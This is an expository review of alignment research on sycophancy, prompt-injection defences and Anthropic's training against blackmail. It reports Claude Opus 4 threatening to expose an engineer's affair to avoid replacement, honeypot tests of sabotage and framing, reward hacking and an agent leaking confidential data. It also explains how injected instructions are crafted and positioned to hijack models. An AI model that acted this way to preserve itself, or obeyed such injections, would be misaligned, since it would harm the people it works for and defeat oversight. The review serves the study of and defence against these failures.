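After training on the synthetic examples, all models with at least 62 billion parameters rejected nearly all the wrong sums, whatever the user thought. The models improved less on the opinion questions, where they matched the user between 4.7% and 10.0% less often. These drops were much smaller than the increases that had come with size and instruction tuning.

The sums are also a weaker test than they look, because every sum is wrong and every user with an opinion agrees with it. A model that had only learned to disagree would get a perfect score. Wei and colleagues did not test correct sums because, in early trials, the models couldn't reliably recognise them even when no user gave an opinion.

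The 8B model got worse and began to agree with every wrong sum. Wei and colleagues suggest that it was too small to judge the claims, so the filter had kept claims it guessed correctly by chance. The template may also have contributed. It uses "is" for every true claim and "is not" for every false one, so a model can find the answer from the wording alone. A model that had learned only this rule would agree with any statement that lacks a "not", including 1 + 1 = 956446. The 8B model did this with or without the filter. The larger models must have learned something better, because the same rule would have made them fail too.

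General ability hardly changed. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, moved by between −1.6% and +0.6%. As a control, Wei and colleagues also trained the models for another 1,000 steps on ordinary instruction data alone, which moved the scores by between −3.6% and +0.7%. This makes their claim of no real loss more convincing than a before-and-after comparison alone would. The instruction data in the mixture probably helped, much as pretraining text had helped InstructGPT. AI agents that designed alignment datasets in 2026 reused the recipe.

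### Training a model to ignore the pressure

Wei and colleagues needed labels to know which claims were true. Consistency training uses the model's own answers instead. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, first asked the model a plain multiple-choice question and recorded its response. They then added a remark in which the user favours a wrong option, and used SFT to teach the model to give its original response anyway. This method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues.

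Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which works on the model's internal state instead of its words. Let $h_{t,l}$ be the vector that the model computes at token $t$ and layer $l$. The loss is the average over tokens and layers of

$$\left\| h^{\text{new}}_{t,l}(\text{prompt with remark}) - h^{\text{old}}_{t,l}(\text{plain prompt}) \right\|^2$$

so the model learns to process the question as if the remark weren't there. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

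They tested both methods on Google's Gemma and Gemini models, using MMLU questions with a wrong suggestion added. The two methods worked about equally well, so the table shows only BCT. Its last column is a rough estimate of how often the model chose the suggested answer because of the suggestion. Even without a suggestion, a model with 70% accuracy gets 30% of questions wrong. If these mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it chooses each one 10% of the time, so the last column subtracts this share.

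| Model | Chose the suggested wrong answer, before → after | MMLU accuracy, before → after | Rough effect of the suggestion, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% → 38.3% | 61.0% → 61.6% | 38 → 26 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% → 20.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% | 22 → 13 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% → 26.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% | 27 → 15 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% → 20.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% | 26 → 15 points |
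| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% → 10.8% | 90.3% → 89.1% | 11 → 7 points |

This is the most direct comparison of the effects of training data and model size. The trained Gemma 3 4B followed the wrong suggestion less often than the untrained 27B model, even though it had far less knowledge. Before training, the larger Gemma 3 model's advantage came almost entirely from making fewer ordinary mistakes. Training nearly halved the effect of the suggestion at both sizes. Size helped more in Gemma 2, where the untrained 27B model did better than the trained 2B model, and the trained 27B model did better than either.

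Irpan and colleagues also trained the models on answers that Chua and colleagues had collected from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. This lowered Gemini's MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it more sycophantic. Training Gemini on its own answers avoided nearly all of the accuracy loss.

### When consistency preserves a fault

Consistency training teaches a model to behave under pressure as it does without it, so Irpan and colleagues warn that it could make a model consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute by first deliberately giving models a fault. To make a model sycophantic, the researchers trained it on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed the correct answer and the model confirmed it. The model then tended to confirm wrong answers as well.

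Consistency training made these models more sycophantic on average, by 10.0 percentage points with BCT and 18.8 with ACT. The BCT result is uncertain, since sycophancy fell in 7 of its 20 runs. The same two methods cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, by about 50 points. Africa and Mani think the results differ because consistency training tends to remove behaviour that varies. Their reward-hacking models tried many different tricks, whereas their sycophantic models gave much the same validation and praise every time.

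They say their results conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues because their models were already sycophantic on the plain prompts. This is a little puzzling, because their example of a plain prompt only asks for a greatest common divisor and gives the model no opinion to agree with. In further experiments, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points across the methods they tested in base Llama models but did not change in the instruction-tuned versions. Training on a model's own answers without selecting or revising them did not increase sycophancy either. The danger therefore seems greatest when a developer applies consistency training before ordinary post-training or to a model that is already sycophantic.

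### Newer measurements across sizes

The PaLM results suggested that larger models are more sycophantic. Later studies have had mixed results. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) found that scale did not reduce sycophancy in Llama 2 and increased it in Qwen models. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), larger models held their position for longer under repeated pressure. In *SyPS* (2026), the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to social cues, but sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion.

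In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) help explain the disagreement. They tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on factual questions that each model could already answer. Each question had two options, and the prompt endorsed the wrong one in various ways. Models switched to the wrong option 55% of the time when an expert endorsed it, 47% when the user was very sure of it and 17% when the user was very unsure.

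They measure a model's preference for the truth as a margin, $S = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false})$. If $S_0$ is the margin without pressure and $\Delta S$ is the change that pressure causes, the model switches when

$$-\Delta S > S_0$$

Suppose pressure lowers two models' margins by the same amount, 2. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 80% starts with a margin of 1.39, falls to −0.61 and changes its answer. A model that gave it 95% starts at 2.94, falls to 0.94 and keeps its answer.

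Larger base models had wider margins, but pressure also tended to move them slightly further, and there was no clear trend in how often they switched. In instruction-tuned models, the margin grew faster with size, and pressure moved larger models less, so they switched less often. Instruction tuning made the model more robust in 17 of 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

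With all model sizes pooled, instruction tuning mainly made models more confident in the truth. Relative to that confidence, De Marez and colleagues detected no change in how far pressure moved the models. They point out that training a model to be less overconfident might therefore make it easier to sway, though nobody has yet shown this.

Post-training can also make a model more sycophantic. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through training and found that most already yielded to users before post-training began. In Olmo 3 7B, sycophancy rose sharply when instruction data was added in a late stage of pretraining. Post-training then reduced it in the Instruct version and increased it in the version trained for long reasoning. Models from the same base yielded on different questions, so testing one doesn't show a developer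 where another is vulnerable. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that SFT exposes models to more sycophantic examples than preference training does, so removing such examples may be part of the remedy.

### What size can and cannot replace

A larger model makes fewer factual errors and is usually more confident in true claims, so it is less likely to accept a false claim out of uncertainty. But size alone did not make GPT-3 follow instructions or make base models switch answers less often, and PaLM became more likely to repeat users' opinions as it grew. In these cases, a developer has to change how the model uses its knowledge, which a fairly short round of training can do.

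How well the training works depends on what the model knows. The synthetic examples of Wei and colleagues worked at 62 billion parameters and backfired at 8 billion. De Marez and colleagues found a similar pattern, although they compared complete post-training pipelines whose data differed between companies. The size threshold isn't fixed, since consistency training worked on a model with only 2 billion parameters. That method requires the model to have an answer to return to, but the answer can be wrong.

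The evidence is much better for factual questions than for opinions. De Marez and colleagues tested only factual questions, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. They cite a study of 30 frontier models in which larger models were more accurate but not more honest under pressure. For small models, they advise developers to measure sycophancy directly instead of assuming that the instruction-tuned version is safer.

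## Prompt injection: training data compared with a changed architecture

Besides deferring too much to their users, models can follow instructions in text that should have no authority, a problem called prompt injection. Suppose a company uses a language model to score job applications. Its software sends the model a single text containing the company's instruction followed by the applicant's résumé. If the applicant has added a line in tiny print asking for the top score, the model may obey it. Prompt injection can also happen when a model summarises a web page or sorts email, and it is most dangerous in agents, which can send messages or make payments on a user's behalf.

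Prompt injection exploits the way a model reads text. The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, called an embedding. The word "delete" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the company or from a stranger, so the model has to work out from context which words are commands. Ordinary instruction tuning teaches it to follow commands wherever they appear. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this with early payphones, which carried control signals and voices on the same line. Callers could get free calls by playing the right tone into the handset, until phone companies separated the two channels.

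*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) compared three undefended Llama models and found that the most capable was the easiest to hijack on every test. Because better models do not solve prompt injection by themselves, developers have tried to teach models the difference between instructions and data with synthetic examples, or to build that difference into the architecture.

### Training on harmless injections

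StruQ's software puts reserved tokens around the instruction and the data, and deletes anything in the data that imitates those tokens. StruQ then trains the model with SFT on a cleaned version of Alpaca's 52,000 synthetic examples. Half of the examples are unchanged. In the other half, a program adds an instruction from another example to the data part, if there is one, sometimes after a fake reply that makes the first task look finished. The model is still trained to answer the original instruction. Nobody has to write malicious commands, because any instruction placed in the data can serve as an injection. Only about 19,000 of the examples have a data part, so fewer than one in five contains an injection.

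Chen and colleagues trained two 7B base models, Llama and Mistral, this way. The best handwritten attacks succeeded 96% of the time against ordinary versions of these models, but no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time against the newly trained ones. Automated attacks, which search for wording that works, still succeeded in up to 58% of cases. The models' usefulness changed little. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older model, Llama's win rate went from 67.2% to 67.6% and Mistral's from 80.0% to 78.7%.

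Sizhe Chen was also first author of the follow-up, *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), which attributed the attacks that still worked to SFT. A model can write so many different texts that raising the probability of the right answer barely lowers that of the wrong one. The researchers therefore switched to DPO. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function. The data contain the function's task, determining whether a number is prime, followed by an injected question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred response is the function, and the rejected response is that dinosaurs are extinct. Both responses already exist in Alpaca, so a program can build the whole dataset by joining strings.

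On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the strongest automated attacks succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. In a test on an older 7B model, SecAlign with a fifth of the data was more secure than StruQ with all of it. Training adjusted less than 0.5% of the weights and took about eight GPU-hours. AlpacaEval scores hardly changed, but MMLU scores fell by two to three points in the two models that Chen and colleagues checked.

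### A shortcut in the training data

Those checks missed a much larger loss. When Chen and colleagues applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B, they also tested the model on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email and file storage. The model completed 58 of 97 tasks before SecAlign training and 6 afterward.

They traced much of the loss to the position of the injections, which had always come at the end of the data. The model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. When a system message full of rules preceded the user's request, the request was the last instruction, so the model returned an empty response.

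Meta SecAlign makes two changes: it puts about half of the injections before the data, and it uses responses generated by the model about to be trained. The model's answer to the original task without the injection is the preferred response, and its answer to the injected task alone is the rejected one. The dataset has 19,157 pairs, and training the 70B model on them took seven hours on eight GPUs.

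The table shows what each change did. SEP is a set of about 9,100 tasks, each with its own injected instruction.

| Version of Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | SEP attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.8% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| Original SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Self-generated responses, injections at the end | 15.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
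| GPT-5's responses, varied positions | 57.7% | 7.7% | 36.2% |
| Self-generated responses, varied positions (Meta SecAlign) | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |

The zeros in the third column are misleading because an agent that does nothing cannot be hijacked. A defence should therefore be judged on both how often attacks succeed and how often the agent completes its tasks. Llama 3.3 did worse on both measures when trained on GPT-5's responses than when trained on its own, even though GPT-5 is a much stronger model. This fits the sycophancy results for Gemini, which also did better when trained on its own answers.

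These results do not show that the training makes agents more capable. The undefended Llama often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck repeating one. The training happened to fix both problems, but Chen and colleagues could not determine why. Three other models each lost one or two points on AgentDojo after the training. On a web-navigation test, the undefended Llama completed 23 of 37 tasks, the SecAlign version 17, and the Meta SecAlign version 22. Meta SecAlign completed only one task fewer than the undefended model, so this test can rule out a collapse in its performance but not a modest loss.

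The security improvement extended to situations unlike the training data. *RAISED* (2026) reports that attacks on tool-using agents mostly stopped working, even though the training pairs contain no tool calls. The model also got better at treating commands as text. When asked to rephrase imperative sentences without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%. However, when *RAISED* applied the recipe to a Gemma model, attack success on two agent benchmarks was already near zero after 313 steps, and further training mainly made the model less useful.

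### Marking every token

Reserved tokens mark only where the data begin and end. In a long document, the nearest marker may be thousands of tokens away from an injected command. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, instead mark every token. They add a learned vector $s$ to each token's embedding $e$, depending on the token's role $r$:

$$e' = e + s_r$$

The four roles are system instruction, user instruction, data and the model's own output. If embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, one embedding per role adds only 16,384 parameters to the model.

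Wu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B either on ordinary Alpaca examples or on examples with StruQ-style injections, with and without the role vectors in each case. This separates the effect of the data from that of the architecture. The table gives average success rates for four kinds of attack. The familiar attacks come at the end of the data, as in training, and the unfamiliar ones at both the beginning and the end.

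| Training data | Role vectors | Familiar attacks | Unfamiliar attacks | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | No | 49.4% | 49.3% | 72.7% |
| Ordinary examples | Yes | 33.7% | 38.9% | 72.1% |
| With injections | No | 0.8% | 17.1% | 72.3% |
| With injections | Yes | 0.2% | 9.7% | 73.8% |

The training data made a larger difference than the changed architecture. Training on injections cut the success rate of unfamiliar attacks by 32 points, and the role vectors alone cut it by 10 points. But the two worked well together. When the attack no longer matched the training examples, adding the role vectors removed almost half of the remaining successes, with no visible loss of usefulness.

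### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a fixed rotation instead of a learned vector. The procedure has four steps:

1. The software labels each token as instruction or data, depending on where it came from.
2. The model looks up every token's embedding as usual.
3. It leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens alone. It splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees, so that $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(-x_2, x_1)$.
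4. The remaining layers run as before.

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, with "delete" at $(3, 1)$ and "remove" at $(2, 1)$. In an instruction, the words keep these values. In a document, "delete" becomes $(-1, 3)$ and "remove" becomes $(-1, 2)$. The dot product of the two versions of "delete" is $3\times(-1) + 1\times 3 = 0$, so they are at right angles. The model can therefore distinguish the command from the quoted word at the first layer.

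The rotation also preserves the relations between words. The dot product of "delete" and "remove" is $3\times 2 + 1\times 1 = 7$ in an instruction and $(-1)\times(-1) + 3\times 2 = 7$ in a document. Words with similar meanings remain similar, so the model should be able to reuse much of what it learned in pretraining. With only two dimensions, a rotated word could easily coincide with another word, but this is much less likely in real embeddings, which have thousands of dimensions. The rotation adds no trainable parameters.

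The model still needs fine-tuning, because its later layers have never processed rotated embeddings. Zverev and colleagues used SFT to update all the weights of six base models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on 51,800 ordinary Alpaca examples that contained no injections. For comparison, they used the same data to train versions with role vectors and versions with only delimiters and an explanatory prompt.

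The main measure is a separation score, which is high if a model follows a stray instruction placed among its instructions but ignores the same sentence placed in the data. Rotation raised this score by 12 to 44 points over the version with delimiters. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on a benchmark of emails, web pages and tables, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on attacks like those in the StruQ paper. Results on the StruQ-style attacks varied widely between models. Qwen3 8B fell from 47.0% to 8.1%, while Llama 2 7B hardly moved, from 44.3% to 43.7%. The Qwen baseline was unstable, with a standard deviation of 29 points over three runs.

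Zverev and colleagues describe usefulness as comparable except for Mistral 7B. That is a little generous, because Llama 3.1 8B also fell from 70.3% to 63.0% on a measure of how often a model carries out legitimate instructions. Mistral fell from 45.0% to 25.3% on the same measure and had the largest gain in separation.

There is good evidence that the rotation itself caused the gain in security. When the researchers took a trained ASIDE model and gave the injected words their unrotated embeddings, the model followed them almost twice as often. They also trained Qwen3 with eight different angles, and 90 degrees gave the best separation.

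The two architectural papers disagree about role vectors. Zverev and colleagues found that role vectors gave almost no protection on average. In the one model they examined most closely, the difference between instructions and data was clear in the first layers but faded in later layers to about the level of the version with delimiters. Most of their models were different from those Wu and colleagues used, which may explain part of the disagreement.

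### Comparing the two routes

The two approaches differ only partly, since both require retraining. Training an 8B model with Meta SecAlign takes less than half an hour on eight GPUs. ASIDE takes up to two or three hours on similar hardware, but this includes teaching a base model to follow instructions, which Meta SecAlign's starting model can already do. ASIDE also needs software modified to pass the model a role label for every token. Both methods assume that the developer knows which text to trust.

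The StruQ and ASIDE papers share some tests, so their results can be roughly compared. Both add the same harmless request to 208 tasks from the same collection. Handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time against models trained on injections, compared with 28% on average against ASIDE. The models and some attacks differ, but the gap is large. Since ASIDE's training data contained no injections, this is evidence that training on injections protects better than rotation alone. It doesn't show how much rotation would help a model that was also trained on injections.

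In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the routes directly by training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with the Meta SecAlign recipe, with ASIDE and with a method of their own, using similar Alpaca-based data each time. Their method adds learned gates to the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Each head's gates scale its attention to trusted and untrusted text. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an injected command. With a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the weights become 0.5 and 0.05, and after rescaling the request gets 91% of the attention. Other heads can leave their gates open, so the model can still read the document.

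The gates are trained with DPO on SecAlign's preference pairs while the rest of the model stays frozen, so the method combines training data with a changed architecture. The table shows how each defence affected answers to ordinary questions with no untrusted text.

| Version of GPT-OSS-20B | Parameters trained | MMLU, question alone | MMLU, after five solved examples | GSM8K, after one solved example |
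|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 83.0% | 82.3% | 93.6% |
| SecAlign | 38 million | 82.8% | 54.4% | 70.9% |
| ASIDE | 21 billion | 83.2% | 74.1% | 93.2% |
| Attention gates | 18,432 | 83.2% | 80.0% | 92.3% |

None of these methods caused a loss in performance on single questions, but a loss appeared when solved examples came before the question, probably because the training data had only one task per prompt. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the larger updates fitted the model to accidental features of that format, while the gates had too few parameters to do so. As an agent, ASIDE completed only 10% of AgentDojo tasks because it rarely produced a usable tool call. Its designers had limited their own work to single-turn tasks.

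These results conflict with those Chen and colleagues reported in the Meta SecAlign paper. Both groups tested Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with five solved examples. Chen and colleagues found almost no change after training (67.7% to 67.6%), while Shilov and colleagues found a fall from 56.3% to 16.1%. Chen and colleagues gave the model the questions as plain text, without the chat format used in training. If Shilov and colleagues used the chat format, that could explain the difference, since the model learned its defence in that format. It would also mean that Chen and colleagues' test missed a loss that ordinary users would notice.

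SecAlign and the gates did about equally well against fixed attacks on agents. Stronger tests, in which the attacker keeps adapting to the defence, have since shown that most such defences are much less secure than their results against fixed attacks suggest. When Shilov and colleagues trained another model to write the injections, its best success rate on GPT-OSS-20B was 97% without a defence, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. An attacker with full access to the weights could still break the gated model, using about three times as much computation.

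Better training can also close some of this gap without a new architecture. *SecPO* (2026) adds stronger attacks to Meta SecAlign's training and replaces the DPO loss. The stronger training attacks cut one adaptive attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 89.1% to 29.2%, and adding the new loss cut it to 12.3%. Average usefulness was almost unchanged, at 47.3% before and 47.5% after.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no model can prevent every injection if instructions and data share embeddings and nothing else enforces their separation. Part of the argument is that a finite training set can't cover every way of rephrasing a command. The proof is a reason to change the architecture, but it doesn't establish how rare training alone could make successful attacks.

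Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not make an agent safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can corrupt what an agent does without giving it any instruction. If a forged invoice lists a thief's account number, an agent that follows only its user's request to pay the bill will still send the money to the thief.

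## Anthropic's ethical-advice dataset against blackmail

Agents can also do harm when nobody is attacking them. In the 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models, a report on how it tested them, Anthropic describes a scenario in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The system prompt told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared its values.

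Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model could use ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, it strongly preferred them, so the designers removed those options. Anthropic saw no sign of blackmail in ordinary use. But an agent should not resort to blackmail even when it has no better options, and models from other companies behaved similarly in later experiments.

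Staged scenarios like this one, which give a model both the opportunity and a motive to misbehave, are called honeypot tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic trained the behaviour out of its models. They mostly report the average of three honeypot tests, which cover blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in their main experiments, misbehaved in 22% of runs. Their most efficient dataset consisted of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and it included no honeypot scenarios.

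### Why the models resorted to blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues started with three possible explanations for this behaviour. Training meant to make the model harmless might have accidentally rewarded it, or training in skills such as coding might have. The third possibility was that safety training did not cover some situations, and that in those situations the model fell back on habits from pretraining.

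The researchers concluded that the blackmail was largely due to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat without tool use, whereas in the blackmail test the model reads and sends emails on its own. Pretraining text includes many science-fiction stories about badly behaved AIs, and the researchers think the model treated the prompt as the start of one.

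In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave it a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The safety training seems to have been tied partly to a character called Claude and to have had less effect when the model played someone else. Training on documents and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, as one would expect if the habits came from pretraining.

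The researchers also changed some of their RL exercises. They kept each user's harmful request but added tool descriptions and a more varied system prompt. The tools were of no use for the request, yet the model improved faster on the honeypot tests. This fits the diagnosis, but the experiment doesn't show which change helped because it made both together.

The evidence against the other two explanations is uneven. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, describes a scaled-down post-training run on a smaller model in which misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. If the safety training had been teaching the model to blackmail people, the rate should have risen. But this run focused on alignment data, and the later RL experiments used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so neither provides much evidence about whether training in coding and other skills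 contributed.

### Training on scenarios like the test

The researchers first trained the model on data very close to the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI's work. The model responded to each scenario, and a second model removed responses in which the first had chosen the unethical option. SFT on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

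They also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model that scored responses in Claude's RL training. This did even worse, they think because the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

The small effect surprised Kutasov and colleagues because every transcript showed the right behaviour in a very similar situation. The effect may have been small partly because the model had written the transcripts itself. The model already behaved well in 78% of test runs, so many of the examples probably repeated what it would have done anyway.

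The researchers then changed how the model wrote its responses by adding instructions to the system prompt, which they deleted before training. In the best version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and act openly within society's rules. If it found a rule unjust, it should argue for changing it but leave the final decision to people. As in the first dataset, the model turned down the bait in every transcript, but it was now more likely to discuss its values when it did. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference. Increasing the data from 29 million to about 85 million tokens reduced the rate to about 1%.

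Two published excerpts show the contrast. In the excerpt from the first dataset, an AI that assesses damaged ships is about to compete with a rival whose hasty assessments have led to accidents, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The AI discusses the threat to each of its goals at some length, then rejects sabotage in a sentence. In the excerpt from the second dataset, an AI faces an unfair comparison of performance figures. It notes that altering the figures would falsify records and plans to document the problem and object through the proper channels.

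Kutasov and colleagues conclude that "the reasons matter more than the actions". "Reasons" here means the explanation in the visible response, since they had switched off the model's separate thinking step in all of these datasets.

The excerpts are also consistent with the model absorbing a set of commitments, which is a little different from learning to reason about ethics. In the second excerpt, the AI describes itself as "explicitly opposed to deception", which is close to the wording of the deleted instruction. A model trained on such responses without the instruction may learn to behave as though the instruction were always there. One could separate the two explanations by training a model on responses that state the same commitments without arguing for them.

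Outside evidence also indicates that a model learns more from an example than the visible action. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of an agent using tools, some of which showed the agent doing something harmful, such as shutting down another agent's process. The trained model leaked confidential information in 24.9% of runs of another of Anthropic's honeypot tests, up from 4.6% before training. When Dixit had a model remove every harmful action from the records before training, the rate was 24.6%. Training on records that were harmless from the start led to a rate of 15.5%. The records contained only tool calls and their results, without explanations, so the difference must have come from the harmless-looking steps. The exact rates are uncertain because the leaking test used a single prompt, but removing only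 the harmful actions clearly left in something that made the model leak more.

Refusals may also be harder to learn from than other demonstrations. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), a safe teacher was about as easy for models to imitate as an unsafe one on the training tasks, but imitation of the safe teacher generalized considerably less well to new tasks.

### Giving advice instead of acting

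Anthropic came to prefer a dataset it calls "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight, and the model gives advice. The model has no tools to call and nothing of its own at stake.

Kutasov and colleagues published one randomly chosen conversation. In it, a security architect for a power grid explains that staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network. The rule dates from an incident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers are now exploiting the delay that approval causes, so the architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. The model declines to name a figure and says that the company's leaders, and perhaps regulators, should decide. It asks what caused the earlier incident and suggests ways to speed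 up human approval, such as having staff approve plans in advance.

Three million tokens of such conversations reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, as did 85 million tokens of the improved honeypot data. If the published conversation is typical in length, the dataset has about 3,000 examples. It has about four times as many tokens as the LIMA dataset.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour, average of three honeypot tests |
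|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, responses that discuss values | 29 million | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios, responses that discuss values | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The 28-fold reduction applies only to the amount of training text. It doesn't include the several rounds of drafting and rewriting that each conversation required, or the testing of many variants of the datasets, which the researchers call one of the most important parts of the work.

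The model's explanations in the blackmail test also changed. In a typical response before the training, the model called blackmail an "ethical gray area" and decided that its goal of serving American interests justified it. In one sample after training on the advice dataset, the model considered five options, including blackmail and passing the gossip on to the company's leaders. It chose to accept the shutdown because the people with authority over that decision had approved it. The stated reasoning may not have caused the choice, but it is the kind of reasoning the dataset was meant to teach.

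### The six steps and what each contributed

The pipeline relies on Anthropic's constitution, a long document that describes how Claude should think, behave and weigh its priorities. It has six steps:

1. The researchers divide the constitution into sections, so that different prompts can cover different parts.
2. Claude invents scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem where a moderate amount is at stake. One example is a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
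3. Claude drafts the prompt.
4. Claude reviews the prompt and rewrites it, with guidance on common faults. For instance, the invented users tended to introduce themselves by name and to give far more background than a real person would.
5. Claude writes a response, with a temporary instruction in the system prompt that encourages it to follow the constitution.
6. A new instance of Claude reads the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit it as well as possible.

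Kutasov and colleagues tested which steps mattered by leaving some out. Without step 4, the misbehaviour rate was 2% instead of 1%, a difference within the margin of error. Without step 6, it was 19%, close to the 22% of a model with no extra training. The dilemmas and sensible advice on them therefore did very little on their own, and nearly all of the benefit depended on the final rewrite.

An invented example shows what such a rewrite might change. A clinic manager has to merge the duplicate records of 40 patients by Friday or lose a grant. A second person must approve every merge, but her colleague is on holiday and she knows his password. The first response might be that she shouldn't use the password, because that is against the rules and could get her fired. It might also suggest asking the IT department for a temporary approver.

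The rewritten response gives the same advice for different reasons. The second check exists because one person can easily miss a bad match, which could put a stranger's allergies in a patient's file. If she logged in as her colleague, the records would show that he had checked the merges when nobody had. The response acknowledges that losing the grant would hurt the clinic and suggests asking the director to name another approver that day. If nobody is available, it advises her to miss the deadline and tell the funder why.

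The first set of reasons mostly doesn't apply to an AI that is about to be replaced, since it has no job to lose. The second set applies quite well. The AI should not get around a check by deceiving or pressuring people, even if it would lose a lot by accepting the outcome. Kutasov and colleagues probably have this sort of transfer in mind when they suggest that the dataset teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers.

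Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, though, because a rewrite can also change the advice, tone and length of a response. It is also a little odd that the responses from step 5 did so badly, since the model had written them under a special instruction, and a similar technique had brought the rate down to 3% with the honeypot data. Perhaps an instruction to behave well makes less difference when the model is only giving advice, because its ordinary advice was already fairly good. If so, the rewrite must have added something that sensible advice usually leaves out.

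Sonnet 4 wrote and rewrote the data for these experiments, so the gain did not come from a stronger teacher. Kutasov and colleagues chose it over the more capable Opus 4, which was more prone to this kind of misbehaviour. Sonnet 4 could evidently recognise and write a better response when given the constitution, and training made this behaviour more common. Constitutional AI relied on the same principle in 2022, and rewriting produced most of the gain there too.

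### Is the advice really unlike the test?

A model that trains on blackmail scenarios and then stops blackmailing people in a test may just have learned to recognise such scenarios. An improvement after training on ethical advice is better evidence of a general change, because a rule like "don't use blackmail material in emails about a shutdown" would never have come up in the training data. Developers care about this because they can't write a training scenario for every situation an agent will meet.

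Results from Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour, support this argument. According to Anthropic, training on scenarios close to the test did not improve results on this assessment. Using an older version of it, Kutasov and colleagues found that a model trained on advice had a better overall score for misaligned behaviour than models trained on the small and large honeypot datasets.

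They find further support in the released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the honeypot scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models, which were not trained on those scenarios. These models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison of the experimental versions of Sonnet 4 is stronger evidence.

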